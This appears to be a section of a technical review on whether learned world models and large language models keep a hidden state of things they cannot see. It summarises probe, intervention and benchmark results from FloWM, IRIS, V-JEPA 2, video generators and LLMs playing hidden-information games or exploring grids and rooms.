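### Why blocks in view score higher without a frame

FloWM receives no frames during the 70 predicted steps, so it observes neither the blocks "in view" nor those behind the agent. A block counts as "in view" if it lies where the camera would be pointing. The convolutional probe still finds these blocks 8 percentage points more often than the ones behind the agent. The difference is still 7.5 points when McMillen and Yilmaz compare blocks last seen equally long ago, so more recent sightings don't explain it.

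They attribute it to what they call write-back. At each predicted step, FloWM draws the predicted frame and writes it into memory as if it had come from the camera. This adds no new information about the blocks, but it can put their positions back into the right cells in a form that is easier to read. When a block enters the view during prediction, the probe's accuracy rises from 89.6% to 94.2%.

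The researchers tried to confirm this by probing the memory just before each write. But they had trained the probe on memories recorded after the write, and it did worse before the write even on blocks that stayed in view. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is right, accuracy on blocks in view partly measures how well FloWM draws, and accuracy on blocks out of view is the better test of memory.

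### Motion the map can't carry

McMillen and Yilmaz compared FloWM with a Kalman tracker, which stores a simple form of belief state consisting of each block's estimated position and velocity, along with the uncertainty of those estimates. The tracker moves its estimates forward at every step and corrects them when it detects the block again. To limit errors over long gaps, it rounds each block's speed along each axis to one of a few allowed values.

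The tracker has a large advantage because the simulator gives it the blocks' true outlines, their positions with a small amount of noise, and the walls' locations. The simulator also identifies which block each estimate belongs to when the researchers score it. FloWM has to work all this out from pixels. The tracker found 91% of the blocks both in view and out of view, using 14 kilobytes of memory compared with FloWM's 5.6 megabytes. These results show what a compact list of objects can hold, but they don't show that a network would learn to build one.

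The researchers then let blocks move diagonally or two cells per step. The table shows accuracy for blocks out of view.

| Memory | One cell along one axis | Diagonal, one cell on each axis | Two cells on at least one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, as released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker limited to a speed of 0 or 1 per axis | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
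| Tracker that may also use a speed of 2 | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

None of FloWM's five copies moves diagonally. The layer that mixes the copies can also move features by one cell, so it could in principle supply the missing motion, but fine-tuning didn't teach it to do so reliably. On the new motion, the probe fails and the released model's error in predicting frames is 23 times as high as on the original videos. Training from scratch on the new motion didn't help either. However, the researchers' own training run on the original motion didn't match the released model, so their training procedure may be part of the problem.

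The tracker can represent diagonal motion as a speed of 1 on both axes, but it loses the faster blocks until the researchers allow a speed of 2. Both memories therefore depend on assumptions about motion. Adding a speed to the tracker's list is easy, whereas FloWM would need 25 copies of its map to cover all the new velocities.

FloWM does better than the tracker on blocks that appeared in only one of the observed frames. After gaps of 100 steps or more, it finds 30% of these blocks, while the tracker finds almost none because it can't calculate a velocity from one position. FloWM seems to infer a block's direction from a single frame, though McMillen and Yilmaz haven't identified the cue it uses.

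### Atari simulators, where the frame shows most of the state

Remembering positions matters much less in Breakout and Pong, because every frame shows the ball, the paddles and the score. The main thing missing from a single frame is how the ball is moving. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examines two networks that learned to simulate these games, the transformer IRIS and the diffusion model DIAMOND. These are the best linear probe scores ($R^2$) for Breakout:

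| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We learn little about the models from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, since a probe can read both from the pixels. The result for the ball is more informative, but a linear probe on thousands of pixels is a weak baseline for finding a small moving object. A small convolutional network could probably locate the ball in the frame, and the study doesn't report such a baseline.

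As noted in the BabyAI comparison, IRIS's transformer barely improves on the ball position extracted by its encoder. That encoder processes one frame at a time, so most of the improvement over raw pixels comes from recognizing the ball rather than remembering it. The study doesn't probe the ball's velocity, which would require combining frames.

The interventions shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and shifting along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as shifting along the ball's. But the study measures only the size of the change, and we would expect a larger shift in almost any direction to change the output more. It doesn't report whether the predicted ball or paddle moved to the position the intervention specified, which is the kind of test the Othello edits passed.

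### An object hidden in plain view

An object can also disappear while the camera stays still. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests this case in V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The model's encoder turns patches of video into vectors, and its predictor learns to fill in the vectors for patches hidden during training.

The test uses pairs of videos that differ only inside a hidden region, where a moving ball either continues or vanishes. The predictor fills in the region from the rest of the video, and the researchers compare its vectors $\hat{z}$ with the encoder's vectors for the two complete videos:

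$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert}.$$

A positive $e$ means the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. For one of the three model sizes, $e$ was positive in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared but in none about 0.3 seconds later. But the average $e$ fell only from +0.014 to −0.030. In a control without a ball, it was −0.094 at the later time, so some trace of the ball remained.

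In another test, a box closed over the ball. A probe on the encoder could detect the ball inside with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, detected the ball in 2% of scenes. A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, could distinguish these scenes from the controls almost perfectly. The output therefore contained information about what had happened earlier, but didn't represent it as a ball inside the box. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was visible, so its success doesn't prove that it stores the state.

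The predictor may be filling in the hidden region from what surrounds it at that moment rather than from earlier frames. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, the same model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two model sizes still lost it almost immediately.

After 3,000 more training steps on artificial scenes with containers, the predictor predicted the ball inside the box every time. But in the test without a box, it often still predicted a ball even when the end of the video showed that the ball had gone. It had learned from the training to predict that hidden objects persist, but not to change that prediction when the video contradicted it.

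### Do generated scenes change while unseen?

Other researchers judge the videos that models generate. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) gave models 225 tasks in which a process, such as water filling a glass, should continue while hidden. The scene goes dark, something blocks the view, or the camera turns away and comes back. A video succeeds only if the process has advanced plausibly and nothing else has changed without explanation.

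Veo 3 succeeded most often, in 8.7% of cases, followed by Sora 2 Pro at 8.1%. All four camera-controlled models scored zero. On average across Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6% of videos when it stayed visible but in only 17.4% when something interrupted the view. The two models could therefore generate most of these changes, but usually not while the changes were out of sight.

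In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assess separately whether an object comes back into view and whether it comes back in the right state. They generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, but only 2,073 showed an object leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the returned object, which gave a score from 0 to 1.

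Gen3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the object back in 73% of its videos. It scored 0.71 on the object's state when the event had moved the object, but 0.56 when the event had changed it in place, for example by folding it. A record of where things were doesn't include how they have changed since. FloWM's built-in shifts wouldn't capture such changes either, because they move an object's features without altering them.

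Larger models didn't do better overall. Increasing one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters raised the share of videos in which the object clearly returned to view from 13.8% to 18.2%, but the score for the object's state fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62.

A model can also look consistent by never turning the camera away. In *Memobench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably a detector found the target after it should have returned to view. None of the ten models scored above 0.6 out of 1. LTX-Video's 0.33 was one of the higher scores, but its camera barely moved and the target often never left the frame.

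These evaluations can't show whether a model lacks the hidden state or has it but fails to draw it. Ma and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why camera-controlled models tend to freeze the scene. Many of these models train on rendered videos in which only the camera moves. Such videos show only part of the scene at a time, but a model can predict them perfectly by remembering each object as it last appeared.

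## Large language models given the full state or only glimpses of it

A general language model trains on many kinds of text. Its training data includes chess games as lists of moves and as printed positions, and houses as floor plans and as stories about people walking through them. Researchers who study such a model usually can't vary how much of the state its training data showed, so they can vary only what they put in the prompt.

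If a model does worse with glimpses than with the full state, the gap reflects how well it infers the state at test time, but not how training on complete or partial observations affected what it stores. To repeat the BabyAI comparison, researchers would have to fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model on the same games, one with the current state at every step and one without.

General models can also keep a state outside their activations, in the text they write as they work. That text becomes part of their input, like the written orders in the permutation tasks. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) distinguishes beliefs in a model's activations, beliefs the model describes in words, and beliefs that a separate program stores as explicit probabilities. Evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Researchers can probe activations only in open models, so most results for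 the strongest closed models concern what those models write.

### Opponents, cards and secret words

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) is the most detailed study of activations. It tests three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on games in which important information stays hidden.

In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B in every round, and the prompt lists all earlier choices and the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the prompt doesn't give. In a simplified poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then all four vote on who doesn't know the word.

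The researchers trained linear probes on a single layer at the last token before the model chose its action. They use "internal belief" to mean only the best estimate a linear probe can extract, whether or not the model uses that estimate. They also asked the models directly, allowing only a short answer without reasoning.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden quantities tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of training a probe. The trained probes had the advantage of learning from hundreds or thousands of labeled games, while the models had no such examples.

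### What the visible features already contain

Sobotka and colleagues included an observation baseline, which the work on the poker model trained on game records lacked. For Llama 3.1 70B and the A-or-B games, they trained a linear predictor on the payoffs, past choices and the other information in the prompt.

| Quantity | Does the prompt determine it? | Baseline on visible features | Probe on activations |
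|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's probability of choosing A | No, but past choices give an estimate | Nearly as good as the probe | Slightly better |
| Equilibrium of the game | Yes | Near chance | Well above chance |
| Which of two types the opponent is | Not with certainty | Near chance | Well above chance |

The first result is weak evidence of inference, because the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A is already a good estimate. The probe might be decoding little more than a record of those choices.

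The equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Suppose a player receives $a$ points when both choose A, $b$ for A against B, $c$ for B against A, and $d$ when both choose B. If one player's gain is the other's loss and both should mix their choices, this player should choose A with probability

$$p = \frac{d-c}{a-b-c+d}.$$

A linear predictor can't calculate this ratio. But the payoffs in the prompt determine the equilibrium, so the model has computed it from a complete observation, as Leela's network does with future moves.

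The opponent's type is better evidence about a hidden state. In one prompt, the first type chooses A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.51. After six As and two Bs, the second type is about 34 times as likely as the first. If the prompt listed the types in the opposite order, the same choices would make the first type more likely. The answer depends on the product of two visible features, which a linear predictor can't compute, just as a linear probe couldn't recover the colors of Othello discs.

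Llama has therefore done part of this calculation before the probe reads its activations. The probe can barely decode the type from the early layers, but by layer 40 the activations cut the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels by almost half. A small neural network trained on the visible features might do as well as the probe, and the study doesn't compare Llama with an untrained copy. The baseline also doesn't cover poker or The Chameleon, so what the probes add in those games is less clear.

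### Where the inference breaks down

The probes identified the type less accurately when doing so took more steps. On the larger models, they were more than 75% accurate when each type had one strategy, but less than 65% accurate when each type had separate strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. Accuracy stayed low when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to work out the strategies itself. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the limits of linear probes can't fully explain it.

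The models' choices didn't follow this pattern. In a version that always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best action against the opponent's true type 94% of the time in the payoffs-only condition, even though the type was hardest to decode there. It may have responded directly to the past choices and payoffs without first working out the type.

The estimates also responded less and less to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the A-or-B games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and in Llama the changes became smaller than the rule requires. Attention could cause this by averaging past choices, as it averaged past moves in the transformers trained on random walks, though the study doesn't test this explanation. A tenth choice moves an average much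 less than a first choice does, but Bayes' rule gives both the same weight.

### From an estimate to an action

To test whether the models use these estimates, the researchers steered the activations along the probes' directions. In the A-or-B games, this moved the models' choices toward those they would make against the target opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was close to chance. The models may still use their estimates despite the weak effect, because Emneby and colleagues found that an accurate probe can rely on directions that hardly affect a network's output.

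A second test compared payoffs without changing any activations. A program that always chose the best action against the decoded strategy would have outscored the models in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the difference, because a model that gives the best action a probability of 99% still scores slightly less than the program. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible gain over random play, and acting on the decoded strategy would have earned it 96% of the rest.

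But the baseline recovered this quantity almost as well from the visible features. Counting the opponent's past choices would probably have produced most of the same gain. The result shows that Llama makes poor use of the available evidence, whether or not it has formed a separate estimate of the opponent's strategy.

Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the better choice, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it was much less consistent when B was better. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

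The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but examined only what these models wrote and chose. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, gave more accurate estimates and showed little of the letter bias. If GPT-5.4 mini had acted on its stated estimates, its payoff would have been higher in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

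### Reasoning about a fully visible grid

Language models can also fail to act on the state when the prompt contains all of it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss 20B to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At every step, they gave the model a text map of the grid and told it whether it was carrying the key, but gave it no history. The model reasoned in writing before each move.

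Linear access to the state got worse during this reasoning. On new combinations of position, key and door, the probes gave these results:

| Property | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Like the BabyAI model with complete observations, the model can still look up the grid in its input, so it doesn't need to keep a copy at the last token.

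Okcu and colleagues also inserted reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's choice followed the inserted text. Editing the model's activations during reasoning gave them much less control over its choice.

### Digits seen through a small window

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) compared complete and partial observation of the same pictures, which contained one or two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Under partial observation, the model saw only a square window that it could move. The window showed about 8% of a picture with one digit and 4% of a picture with two. The study tested ten models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash; Claude 5 Sonnet, Opus and Fable; GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol; Qwen 3.8 27B; and GLM-4.6V.

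The models recognized 83% to 99% of single digits when they could see the whole picture, but only 14% to 65% when they saw it through the window, even when all their past glimpses stayed in the prompt. In two other set-ups, the model could see only its current glimpse and had to rely on written notes. One of these also gave it a map of what it had found at each coordinate.

With two digits, no model exceeded 30% in any of these three set-ups. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column gives their accuracy when the researchers assembled the glimpses from the run with written notes into one picture.

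| Two digits | Whole picture | All past glimpses | Written notes | Notes and map | Assembled picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 5% | 20% | 14% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 22% | 6% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude 5 Opus | 91% | 13% | 13% | 15% | 67% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 89% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, more reasoning | 79% | 29% | 3% | 5% | 26% |

Notes and maps had no consistent effect, and with 100 pictures per score, differences of a few points mean little. The map did help Gemini 3.7 Flash explore. With it, the model returned to places it had already visited on 14% of moves, down from 45%. But written notes can preserve mistakes. Toh and colleagues examined 39 of this model's failures. In 17, it had recorded a wrong digit, and in 15 of those it kept that digit in its final answer.

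The assembled pictures contain nothing that the models hadn't already seen, so Claude 5 Opus's rise from 13% to 67% shows that much of its difficulty was in combining the glimpses, or in describing them well enough to combine later. GPT-5.6 Sol more often failed to look in the right places. It saw parts of both digits in only 38% of its runs with notes.

Some ways of running the test produced scores above the 30% ceiling. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 47% in an ordinary conversation that kept all its images and thoughts, and 63% when it could write and run programs. It used the programs to stitch the glimpses together, which put the state in a file outside the model. GPT-5.6 Terra could do the same but rarely did, and its score on single digits didn't improve. With all past glimpses available, doubling the window's width raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on two digits from 22% to 74%.

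### Rooms and written maps

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects. A model could turn, look and walk to objects it could see, and it decided when to stop. It then answered questions such as what it would see from another place. One version of the task described each view in words, and the other showed pictures. For comparison, the models also answered questions using observations collected by a program that explored systematically.

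| Average score | Text, program explores | Text, model explores | Pictures, program explores | Pictures, model explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 72.0% | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 81.5% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.6% | 65.9% | 43.1% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 95% in both versions when given the true map. They could therefore use a complete state in the prompt, but often failed to gather or reconstruct one from partial views.

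Zhang and colleagues also had the models write a map at every step, with coordinates and directions for the objects seen so far. The final maps scored 32% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3 Pro when the models were given pictures, compared with about 80% for both when they were given text. Objects that a model had first placed correctly often moved to wrong positions in later maps.

The models wrote these maps in response to a prompt; the maps were not decoded from activations. Models with better maps tended to answer more questions correctly, but making them write a map first slightly lowered their scores. The researchers conclude that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps they write. That may be true, but a wrong map in the prompt could also lower scores by misleading a model that would otherwise have used its original observations. Probing an open model's activations before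 and after it writes the map would help distinguish these explanations.

In a final test, the researchers moved or turned four objects and let the models explore again. When GPT-5.2 explored through pictures, its new map repeated the old direction for 69% of the turned objects, compared with 5.5% when it explored through text. The researchers call this belief inertia. But GPT-5.2 was already no better than chance at recording directions from pictures, so it may have repeated the old directions because it couldn't tell from them which way the objects now faced.
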